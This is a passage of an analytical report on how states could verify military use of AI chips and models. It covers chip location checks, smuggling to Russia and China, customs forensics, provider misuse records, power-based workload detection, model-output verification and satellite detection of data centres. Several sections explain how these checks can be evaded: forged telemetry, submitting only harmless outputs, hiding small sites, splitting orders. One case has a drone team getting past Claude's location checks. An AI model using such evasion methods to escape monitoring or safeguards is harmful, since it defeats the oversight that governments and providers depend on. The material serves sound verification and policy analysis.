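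A customer who diverts chips is unlikely to install the software on them. But Nvidia knows roughly how many chips its customers have bought, so it can look for those that never report. If a neocloud buys 10,000 chips and only 7,000 ever appear in the system, Nvidia has a reason to ask about the other 3,000. The missing chips are unlikely to be sitting unused, because Epoch puts the price of accelerators at $30,000 to $40,000 or more each, and an owner who leaves thousands of them switched off for months loses a lot of money.

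The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks. A bipartisan group of eight members introduced it in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a version in the Senate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the bill is appealing partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security has very few resources for tracing smuggled chips through many countries.

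The bill as drafted would allow several kinds of evidence. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists inspections of facilities, written assurances from companies, and signals that a chip sends when it comes online. These vary greatly in strength. A written assurance is only as reliable as the company that gives it, whereas a signed and timed reply from a chip is hard to fake as long as the signing key stays secret.

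The industry has disputed that the strongest option would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100s. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that chips can't be located to within a country, but it doesn't show whether the method would withstand a state that tries to extract the keys.

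As of 9 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was in the House's final version of the annual defence policy bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The bill also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the Match Act. Foster wants to go further in the new year with a law that would stop an advanced chip from connecting until someone had verified its operating licence.

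### The same tools applied to edge modules

Counting at the factory works for accelerators because they need scarce parts, such as high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging. A Jetson Orin needs neither, because it uses the same general type of memory as phones and laptops. Samsung makes its processor with an older 8-nanometre process that does not use EUV light, so ASML's monopoly on EUV machines does not help with counting either. The quantities are also tiny by the industry's standards. If a wafer yields a hundred usable processors, thirty wafers are enough for the 3,000 drones that carry M.

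Epoch's method of tracing owners would not work well either. It relies on a few customers so large that analysts estimate their purchases and Nvidia discusses them with investors. Jetsons go to universities, robot makers, camera companies and hobbyists, often through distributors. At the Orin NX's launch price of $599, modules for all 3,000 drones would cost about $1.8 million, which is less than the cost of 60 data-centre accelerators at Epoch's prices and too little for investors to notice in anyone's accounts.

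Estimating the total from revenue would also be difficult, because Jetson models vary several-fold in price. Suppose Nvidia earned $600 million from them in a year (again an invented figure). It would have sold two million modules at an average price of $300, but one million at $600. The difference is a hundred times B's fleet of 10,000 drones. Even with an exact figure for worldwide shipments, A would have to work out how many modules reached B, how many of those went to its armed forces, and how many went into drones rather than ground robots or laboratory equipment.

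Sales records get less useful with each resale. A distributor may sell a module to a company that builds it into a larger board and sells the board to a trader, who sells it to a drone factory. The manufacturer may know only the first of these buyers. Nvidia has said that it "cannot track products after they are sold". HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips* contrasts this with Foster's view that the technology exists. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Nvidia was talking about second-hand Jetsons and Foster about advanced chips, which are connected to a network while in use.

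A registry could include edge modules, since each can carry a serial number. If distributors recorded every buyer, investigators who found a module in a weapon could at least trace it through the first few sales. Keeping the registry up to date would be much harder. Inspectors can count 10,000 accelerators in one data centre, but 10,000 edge modules might be spread across 4,000 places. The registry would also still list modules destroyed in drone strikes, since B would be unlikely to report each loss.

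Location checks would fail for a different reason. A Jetson could hold a private key, because the family already supports secure start-up with keys stored in the chip. But a drone spends most of its life switched off in a crate and may have no radio link in flight, and no army would let its weapons report their position to a server that another country trusts. A could not infer anything from the lack of a response either. An accelerator that never connects is suspicious because leaving it idle is expensive, but plenty of Jetsons sit in drawers or work offline in farm machinery.

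Location checks can expose a chip that is in a country where it should not be, but even a perfect reply would not show what the chip is used for. If B can legally buy the module, or makes its own, A would expect a reply from inside B whether the module was in a delivery robot or an attack drone.

A stricter design would make the module stop working unless it regularly renewed a licence online. This would cause trouble for every civilian user who works offline, and B could avoid it by switching to a board without the lock, such as one built around the Rockchip RK3588. The Chip Security Act is unlikely to require such a lock on today's Jetsons, because it targets the advanced chips that smugglers take to China, and the whole Orin family falls below the export thresholds for those chips.

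## How much hardware is diverted, and how is it found out?

Hardware is diverted when it moves from its declared buyer or use to an undeclared one. If B obtains its drone modules this way, the manufacturer's sales records will list a buyer in another country, perhaps a fictitious robotics company. The people involved have good reason to hide the diversion, so the public evidence comes mostly from customs records, criminal investigations and the wreckage of weapons.

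### Nvidia products in Russia

On 5 December 2026, the investigative team of Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, published an analysis of customs records going back to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. According to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026), Yle found that more than 300 companies had sold at least $108 million worth of Nvidia products to Russian buyers. Most of this hardware was under US or EU sanctions when it shipped.

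Nvidia does not supply Russia directly, so the goods went through intermediaries. Most were registered in China, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Yle* (2026), and others operated from the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and Finland. Nearly 80 of them have appeared on American or EU sanctions lists. Most of the intermediaries shipped Nvidia products to Russia only once, as *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) also reports.

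Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, but commercial brokers sell records of individual shipments. Yle used such records in an earlier investigation of Finnish exporters. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that Yle got them from an unidentified foreign commercial operator and also used police files, court documents and a commercial database.

One of the buyers was Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* (2026) describes two routes to it. Luminor, a company in Vantaa, Finland, supplied it with Nvidia chips at least once. Luminor's chief executive is charged with breaching sanctions and denies it. On the second route, Nvidia computer equipment travelled from Türkiye to Russia, and the documents list another Finnish company, Finnlife, as the logistics agent. Finnlife's owner also denies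 any breach and says the goods were not restricted (Petryszyn, *Rosja kupiła sprzęt NVIDII za ponad 100 mln euro mimo sankcji*, 2026). An investigator who looked only at Finnish exports would have missed the second delivery, because the goods left from Türkiye.

Some of the Russian buyers supply the arms industry directly, but customs records often don't show where the goods go next, because a sale from one Russian company to another crosses no border. Russia's federal nuclear centre, which develops nuclear weapons, tried to buy Nvidia computing modules through Russian intermediaries, according to BlackSeaNews' *Російський ядерний центр намагався закупити компоненти NVIDIA попри санкції* (2026).

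Most sellers appear only once, perhaps because the organisers use a company for a single delivery and then move on to another. In that case, sanctions on the first company come too late. Alternatively, the records may be incomplete, and some of these companies made other deliveries that Yle could not see. If so, other sellers are probably missing from the records altogether.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. One common method, Chao's estimator, squares the number of species seen exactly once and divides by twice the number seen exactly twice. If 200 of the sellers appeared once and 40 appeared twice (invented figures), the method would give an estimate of at least 200² ÷ (2 × 40) = 500 missing sellers. It assumes that the records are roughly a random sample of shipments, which is doubtful when some of the senders are hiding. Still,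 a list full of single appearances may be far from complete.

### What a customs record can show

A customs entry typically gives the date, sender, recipient, product code, weight and declared value of a shipment, with a short description of the goods. Yle's figure of $108 million is a total value, which is a poor guide to quantity. It would buy about 2,700 to 3,600 data-centre accelerators at $30,000 to $40,000 each, or about 180,000 Jetson Orin NX modules at the launch price of $599. Intermediaries add margins, so the real number would be lower in either case.

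Estimating how many Jetson modules Russia received requires knowing how the total divides between products. Assuming the launch price, Russia received about 9,000 modules if Jetsons made up 5% of the total, and about 90,000 if they made up half.

Product codes are too broad to identify the hardware in a shipment. Most countries classify goods with the same six-digit codes, and the code for computer parts and accessories, 8473.30, can cover a gaming card, an accelerator card or a Jetson module. A Jetson already built into a small computer may fall under the code for complete processing units, which also covers much larger machines. An analyst can tell these products apart only from a written description that names the model, or perhaps from the value per kilogram.

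Importers also omit details from customs descriptions. Russian customs figures for 2024 showed a 95% fall in imports of Intel processors, TechSpot reports. But the Russian computer maker Rikor said it had bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30% more than the year before. One industry executive suggested that the word "processor" was often missing from the paperwork. If so, searching the records for that word would have missed those shipments and overstated the effect of sanctions.

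In 2023, Russia imported more than $1.7 billion worth of American and European chips. The customs records that Bloomberg reviewed included manufacturers such as Intel and AMD, but not who sold the chips to Russia or when they were made. Without a production date, an investigator cannot tell a recent breach of sanctions from the sale of old stock.

Small goods may never enter the records. All 3,000 modules for the drones that carry M would fit into a few large suitcases. A server with eight accelerators needs a pallet and is much harder to smuggle across a border.

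### Comparing two countries' records

Comparing the records at both ends of a trade can reveal false paperwork. A legal shipment should appear once in the exporting country's statistics and once in the importing country's. The two values should be close but not identical, partly because importers usually include freight and insurance. Suppose a trading hub reports $10 million in chip exports to country B, while B's customs service records $60 million in chip imports from that hub. Shipping costs cannot explain a sixfold difference, so some of the exporters probably declared another destination or product.

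*How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* compares exporters' figures with Russian import records for "Tier 1" goods, the group of integrated circuits at the top of the Western list of items to keep from Russia. In the United Nations' Comtrade database, which collects countries' trade reports, exports of these goods to Russia in 2022 and 2023 were between a third and a half of their pre-invasion level. Those figures alone would suggest that the embargo had succeeded. But Russian records show that imports rose after March 2022, reached almost $300 million in December and then settled at about $200 million a month in the first half of 2023, well above their usual level. Most of the increase came from Hong Kong and China.

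A Finnish case shows how investigators can discover a false destination. Finnish Customs suspects a company of sending 135 trucks and 29 trailers, worth €17.5 million, to Russia in 2022 and 2023. The company declared that the vehicles were only passing through Russia to Kazakhstan or Türkiye, but investigators found that a Russian truck dealer had cleared them through customs as imports, according to Finnish Customs' *Preliminary investigation of aggravated regulation offence completed* (2026).

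The method fails if both sides give the same false description, and it cannot detect goods that cross the border without paperwork. It also requires B's import records. Journalists can buy Russian import records, but B could classify its own, or falsify them if it knew A was reading them.

Investigating diversion is also slow. Finnish Customs completed its investigation in May 2026, more than two years after the last export. A delay that long would fail Nitze's test, because an army can build and use up several generations of attack drones in two years.

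### Servers from a pharmaceutical company

In the best-documented large delivery of accelerators to Russia, Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers, according to TrendForce, which cites Bloomberg's reporting from late 2024. TechSpot adds that the company shipped them within five months, that they were worth around $300 million, and that records identified Nvidia H100s in 998 of them. This model holds eight accelerators, so Russia probably received nearly 8,000 H100s.

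The price supports that figure. The servers cost about $270,000 each on average, or $34,000 for each of the eight accelerators, which is within the normal price range for an H100 even though that also covers the rest of the server.

These servers were worth almost three times as much as all the Nvidia products in Yle's investigation, which covered a longer period. Yle's total therefore probably excludes most of the servers, perhaps because they were Dell machines and Yle counted only goods declared as Nvidia products. In any case, $108 million is a minimum, and the true value could be several times higher.

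The exports were legal under India's trade rules, so the exporter had little reason to disguise the servers from Indian customs. This may be why the records were so informative. If the exporter had called the servers "office computers", the number of H100s would have been much harder to establish.

Other sellers work on a similar scale from a few locations. TrendForce describes Indian companies that obtained AI chips in Malaysia and sent them through India to Russia. It also describes a single office address in Hong Kong linked to about $4 billion worth of chips. An address is sometimes a better lead than a company name, because registering a new company is easier than setting up a new office and warehouse.

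### Accelerators smuggled to China

China is a much larger market for smuggled accelerators, and estimates of its size are very uncertain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into the country in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. CNAS had to rely on indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that smuggled chips may have outnumbered official sales by the end of 2025, in which case China held more than 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

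Investigators can also look for missing accelerators by checking electricity use. Suppose a company in Southeast Asia buys 20,000 of them for a data centre with 15 megawatts of power (invented figures). At the 1,472 watts per chip that Epoch calculated for CoreWeave, the building can run only about 10,000. The other half may be in storage or waiting for a new building, but an investigator would have good reason to ask to see them. This check works for accelerators because they use so much power, but drone modules use too little for it to help.

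Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had denied for years that anyone was smuggling the company's chips into China. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that advanced AI chips had been smuggled to China.

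Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). The senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, and about Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, warned of a possible "cover-up".

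The admission makes it hard to dismiss smuggling as a rumour, but it does little to narrow the estimated number of smuggled chips, which ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Some of the accelerators that reach China continue to Russia. An investigation by the outlet Gamers Nexus, summarised by RBC-Ukraine, found that shell companies had moved H100s and H200s along this route. When the scandal around Huang broke in November, the Chinese intermediaries were running out of stock. They tried to order from an independent American IT company, which refused because it feared prosecution. A count of chips smuggled into China therefore includes some that went on to Russia, and adding it to a count for Russia would count those chips twice.

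### What diversion means for the number of weapons

Diverted accelerators and diverted modules affect different parts of A's question. The nearly 8,000 H100s in the Indian servers have about as much computing capacity as 470,000 of the 8-gigabyte Orin Nanos. The H100s could help to train M, or run it in a data centre that sends targets to all 10,000 of B's drones. But they would not increase the number of drones that carry M on board beyond 3,000. B would also need few of them to keep its on-board software up to date, because compact detectors take little computing to train.

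For $1 million, B could buy about 30 accelerators, which would hardly change what it can train. The same money would buy nearly 1,700 Orin NX modules, enough to increase the number of drones with M on board by more than half. A smuggling case worth little in dollars could therefore matter a great deal to A, while one worth $300 million might not change the number of these drones at all.

Ukraine's military intelligence has recovered Jetson Orins from a cruise missile and two types of drone, so some diverted modules certainly end up in weapons, but by no means all. Even a reliable count of diverted modules would therefore not show how many went into weapons. The customs total is a minimum for Russia's imports, because some are missing from the records. The number that went into weapons could be lower than that total, because many of the modules may have gone elsewhere, or higher, because of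 the unrecorded imports.

### What Nvidia and its distributors could record

Nvidia regards Jetsons as consumer products. After reports in July 2025 of a Jetson Orin in the MS001, a Russian version of the Iranian-designed Shahed drone, the company told TechSpot that it sold the modules to students, developers and start-ups. It promised to cut off any distributor it found violating American export controls. It has also said that it cannot track products after sale, and it did not answer when Yle asked how it keeps them out of Russia.

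Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rejects this defence. After Yle published its findings, he argued that a company that can keep its chips out of missiles and drones is responsible if it does not. 24 Канал's *Россия закупила чипы на 100 миллионов евро в обход санкций* (2026) quotes him and reports his view that Nvidia has real influence over its distribution channels.

His argument depends on what Nvidia can control. Under American law, an exporter must not go ahead with a sale if it knows, or has good reason to know, that the goods are going to a prohibited buyer, but it does not have to follow every module through every later resale. This duty is narrower than the one NEWSru.co.il describes, which is to monitor who the end buyer is. Nvidia's compulsory location software for accelerators goes further than the law requires, but it would not work for modules in drones, so the company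 is probably right that it cannot track Jetsons directly.

Nvidia could still learn far more about the first sale. Distributors could record each module's serial number, the buyer's legal name and address, and the intended use. Many must already keep some of this for invoices and warranties. Nvidia could require them to keep it in a common format and to report large or unusual orders. If sales in a small country rose from 500 modules a year to 5,000 (invented figures) without a new robotics industry to explain the increase, someone could investigate before the modules turned up in wreckage.

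A rule that covered only large orders would be easy to evade. B could obtain 3,000 modules by ordering ten through each of 300 companies, and ten is a normal order for a university laboratory. Distributors would have to pool their records to notice that many of the buyers shared an address, a bank account or a freight agent. Pooling would mean collecting data on thousands of ordinary customers and asking competing distributors to reveal whom they sell to. Even then, a genuine robotics company could buy the modules legally and resell them later, and the pooled records would give no reason to suspect it.

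Better records would help most after a Jetson had been recovered and traced to its first buyer, because an investigator could then see what else that company had ordered. If the same order included 2,000 modules of the same type, A would know the quantity, model and date, none of which it could reliably get from a customs total in dollars. It would still have to find out how many of the other 1,999 modules had gone into weapons.

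## What do data centres and cloud records reveal about military use?

Once an accelerator is running in a data centre, somebody usually keeps records of its use, whether the company that rents out the chip, the company whose model runs on it, or the army that owns it. Unlike customs entries, these records can show what the hardware is doing. How useful they are to A depends on who holds them and on whether B rents M as an online service or has its own copy of the weights.

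### What a provider can see

A cloud company that rents out AI chips knows each customer's name and payment details, the network addresses they connect from, and how many chips they use and for how long. It does not normally look at the programs running on the chips. When a company offers its own model as an online service, every query and answer also passes through its servers.

Customer checks compare the name on an account with identity documents, payment records and sanctions lists. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed AI agreements, and only two would require companies that rent out computing power to make these checks. A verified name may not help much if B's army buys through a contractor, because the account then belongs to a software company with many other customers.

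Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows in unusual detail how much a model provider can learn about a weapon. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, found a team in Russia using its programming tool, Claude Code, to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The work began in mid-May 2026. Anthropic could reconstruct much of the design from the team's sessions. A small language model on each drone would decide whether to attack, observe or return to base, and other software would steer the drone to its target. The on-board model could select targets, including people, and order the detonation without a human, so the finished drone would have been an autonomous weapon. The team had also trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine and loaded code onto real circuit boards.

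Anthropic learned much less about who these people were. It linked nine accounts to the team, but eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. It concluded that the team was probably a small group of freelancers with ties to a regional university, not a state body. The team claimed to have funding from Russia's defence ministry and two other state programmes, which Anthropic could not verify. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, but the team had got past its location checks.

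These records do not show how many drones, if any, used the software. Anthropic saw simulated flights and tests on circuit boards, and it reports no production. If the team had finished the software, a factory could have installed it on ten drones or ten thousand without anyone sending Claude another query. Claude would not have run on the drones; it helped to build the software, as M did for perhaps 6,000 of B's drones.

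The team also rented a graphics processor to train its models. The rental company presumably billed it for some hours of computing, and the bill would look much like one for a student project.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but a ban doesn't remove software that a customer already has. In another Anthropic case, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. The platform runs on local computers with a different model, so the ban stopped the consultant's work with Claude but didn't affect the platform.

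Anthropic describes six cases of work on weapons or support for weapons programmes, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. It chose them as notable examples of what it had detected, so they can't show how common such projects are. Developers who run an open model on their own computers would not appear in a provider's records.

### Models on government networks

When an army runs a model on its own systems, the provider can no longer see most of how the model is used. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, which designated the company a supply chain risk in early 2026 after it refused to drop two restrictions on the use of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

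The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, the company has no access to it and can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Software on the system gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores. Its terms have always prohibited using the model for lethal autonomous warfare, but the company has no technical means of enforcing this and no direct way to monitor it.

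In April, Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for deployed models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in denying that it could interfere, but the government had the opposite interest because its case had relied on the company having secret access. The government eventually backed away from that claim, so the finding that Anthropic could not interfere is more reliable than a company's statement about itself usually is.

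During the war on Iran, Claude reportedly ran within Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system. On 28 February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told Bloomberg that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He also said that the use had not violated the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

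If the system worked that way, Maven counts only under the broader definition that includes AI advice, and even then we couldn't work out the number of weapons from the public figures. Stan reports that the Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the platform's help, but one aircraft can hit several targets in a day, and one target may take several missiles. Knowing that Claude was part of the platform also doesn't show how many of the strikes used its output.

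The Pentagon or its contractors may have logs with the answers to some of these questions. In A's case, the equivalent logs would belong to B. A could ask M's developer for its records, but if B runs M on a military network, the developer may know only that it delivered a file.

Logs would be most useful if M controlled the drones directly from a server. Each drone would then need its own connection, and the server would probably record an identifier for each. Anyone with those records could count the different identifiers that appeared in a month. But the count would miss drones still in their crates, and B might reuse an exploded drone's identifier for a new one. A would also have to obtain the logs and have some reason to believe that B had not edited them.

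### From a bill to a type of work

Without access to queries, A might still learn how much computing B's army bought. Suppose a cloud company's records show that a contractor rented 100 H100s for 30 days, or 72,000 chip-hours. By the earlier estimate, ten attempts at training a compact detector take less than fourteen chip-hours, so the contractor could complete more than 5,000 such projects. The same chips could instead run that detector on live video from all 10,000 of B's drones for the whole month, using about half their capacity, or answer questions about army pensions. Because the bill would be the same for all three uses, A could not use it to tell which one the contractor chose.

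Workload classification infers the type of computing, such as training or inference, from physical signs like power use. In each step of training, the chip runs the model on some examples, works out how each weight contributed to the errors, and then updates the weights. In inference, the chip only runs the model. Updating the weights mostly involves moving data in and out of memory, so the chip's power use drops briefly.

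Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether a probe clamped around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 could reveal what the chip was doing. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran seventeen open language models and performed 25 other tasks. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Disguising training as inference made it harder to detect but slowed it by at least 28%.

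The experiment used one chip. If the same error rate applied in a data centre with 10,000 chips, one round of measurements would mislabel about 300 of them. Repeating the measurements would correct some errors, but probably not all, because the classifier might misjudge the same program every time. All seventeen models were language models with at least 4 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to a small image detector.

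An easier method uses the power and temperature readings that the chip already reports. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses these readings to detect training without slowing the chip. But the readings pass through software that the operator controls, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator could forge them or replay old ones. Their probe avoids this problem, but B would have to give A's inspectors physical access to the hardware in a military data centre, and the inspectors would probably have to stay on site.

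A single electricity meter for the whole building would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models what such a meter would record as a sum:

total power = main training run + smaller training runs + fine-tuning runs

For comparison, it replaces the main training run with inference that has the same share of peak power but uses less power on average. The detector has to detect the difference even though the smaller runs produce similar rhythms. The loads are simulated, and a real building would also have cooling equipment and other customers.

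Better classification would help A find out whether B is training something large. It would help much less with weapons already in service, because an office chatbot and a targeting system both show up as inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as developers do more computing after the initial training.

Some methods can also distinguish kinds of inference. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system that did so with 87–93% accuracy by using very detailed performance counters. Collecting that data made the work take 13 to 54 times as long, which is too slow for military systems that have to respond quickly. Even a perfect result would only narrow down the kind of model, and B could have many models of the same kind.

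### Checking which model gave an answer

If B declares that a data centre runs only M, A could check by giving a trusted copy of M the same inputs and comparing the answers. But the answers often differ even when nobody is cheating. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend slightly on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware and with how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a language model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even with random sampling turned off.

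Their own method allows for these small differences. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible token a score, the software adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total wins. The random numbers depend on a starting value called a seed. If the provider shares the seed, a verifier with the same model can calculate the totals again and see how far the provider's token was from winning:

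gap = highest total − total for the provider's token

Suppose the verifier's totals are 2.50 for "north", 2.49 for "east" and 1.00 for "west". If the provider's answer was "north", the gap is zero. "East" gives a gap of 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. "West" gives a gap of 1.50, which suggests a different model or different settings. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with those from honest runs.

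More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the tests. Karvonen and colleagues compressed the models to 4 bits per weight to see whether the method could detect a subtle change. With 300 tokens of output, they could distinguish the compressed models from the originals with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered sample looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. A slight change to the sampling settings was harder to detect when the two sides used different types of chip.

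This requires no extra work from the provider, because its ordinary answers serve as evidence. The verifier has to run the model, but processing a finished answer is often three to five times faster than writing one. A second version of the method needs only two tokens, but the provider must also send compressed data from the model's internal calculations.

The main difficulty for A is that the verifier needs M's weights as well as the prompts and answers, so B would be handing over its targeting software and a record of its operations. Both sides could instead jointly guard a small computing cluster that reruns a sample of B's work and reports only whether the answers matched. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes such clusters in its plans for verification, but lists building them as a task still to be done.

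With a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, B could prove that it had carried out a calculation correctly without sharing the model's weights. But the proofs are so slow that a military campaign could end before B had proved where one target list came from. According to figures that Karvonen and colleagues collected, one system takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model. With another system and a 13-billion-parameter model, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

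*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of a model's layers. In tests on small artificial models, the verifier rejected all seven kinds of altered or mismatched proof. However, the paper's figures for a 70-billion-parameter model imply that one random check would miss a single false section about 98% of the time. This matters less if B has replaced M with an entirely different model, because every layer would then be wrong and any sample would reveal the substitution.

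Hardware could also help verify which model is running. Some chips can run a program in a sealed-off area and produce a signed record of what was loaded there, which is called attestation. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the main commercial services do not yet offer this for model outputs. Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock do not make it available to customers, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a feature. The paper estimates that providers could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it.

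All these methods check the answers that B submits, so B could submit only the harmless ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes preventing this with a device that would record all traffic entering and leaving the data centre as hashes, short values that change if the data changes but do not reveal it. B would later have to show that its declared work accounted for all the recorded traffic, and any unexplained traffic would suggest undeclared work.

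If everything worked, A would know that M had produced a particular answer at a particular time. The answer might be a list of twelve coordinates. An officer could assign one drone to each, send three drones to the same place, or ignore the list. The proof covers only what leaves the data centre, so it cannot show what happens to the list afterwards.

Baker and colleagues treat checking declared uses and ruling out undeclared ones as separate tasks. Their plans cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and many of the technologies they describe still need to be built or tested against determined cheating. Verification at that scale could cover the development of a frontier model, but running models for B's drones would take far fewer chips, which B could put in an undeclared building.

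### Finding undeclared data centres

Satellites can find large data centres mainly because of their cooling equipment. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which has to be removed from the building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite detection is reliable above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A 10-megawatt data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. Smaller sites use more ordinary cooling equipment.

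| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How common the equipment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have them |

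The smallest of these sites fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Closer photographs from a drone or aircraft would show more detail, but only of the outside, and B can keep A's aircraft out of its airspace.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is limited. It comes mostly from a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. In its test, the classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. A method that could find half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time, so the true detection rate for small sites could be well above zero. The test had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure is based on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies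 may do better.

Searching a whole country also produces false alarms. If B has 100,000 buildings of a suitable size and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of them (invented figures), A would have 1,000 ordinary buildings to rule out by other means.

Electricity records could help identify data centres, which draw a high and steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to examine one by one. The same estimate puts the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these. A would also need B's electricity companies to cooperate, or another way to get their records.

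Public sources such as building permits and news reports become less useful as sites get smaller. Epoch AI, which maps large data centres, warns that it can overlook sites below 100 megawatts because nobody has written about them. That threshold is ten times the satellite limit, partly because Epoch needs some hint of where to look. Epoch also says that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave researchers "in the dark about who uses it, and how much they use", according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

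These limits assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If B does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected, though the larger size would be difficult to hide. Perhaps a million accelerators are still untraced worldwide, so the number of missing chips doesn't rule out a site that large. People may be a better source than satellites for finding a large hidden data centre, because it needs builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. They would probably be less help in finding a container with 100 chips, which needs very few people.

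### When a hidden site matters

Whether A should worry about a data centre it has missed depends on what B would use it for. For training a large model, the data centre's size matters because training takes so much computing. The strictest limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. 100 H100s running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed would need about 290 days to reach that limit, while 10,000 would need about three days. A could therefore hope to find the sites where B could train such a model quickly, but could easily miss a container where B was training one slowly.

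Remote control needs far fewer chips. On the earlier estimates, one H100 could run the 25-million-parameter detector on live video from nearly 200 drones. About 51 H100s, enough to fill half a container, could serve all 10,000 of B's drones at once. If M were a large language model that planned missions, B would need more chips per drone, but it would not have to run the model on every frame. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly argues that, because inference needs relatively few chips, monitoring what people ask AI models to do gives high confidence only if it covers virtually all the relevant clusters.

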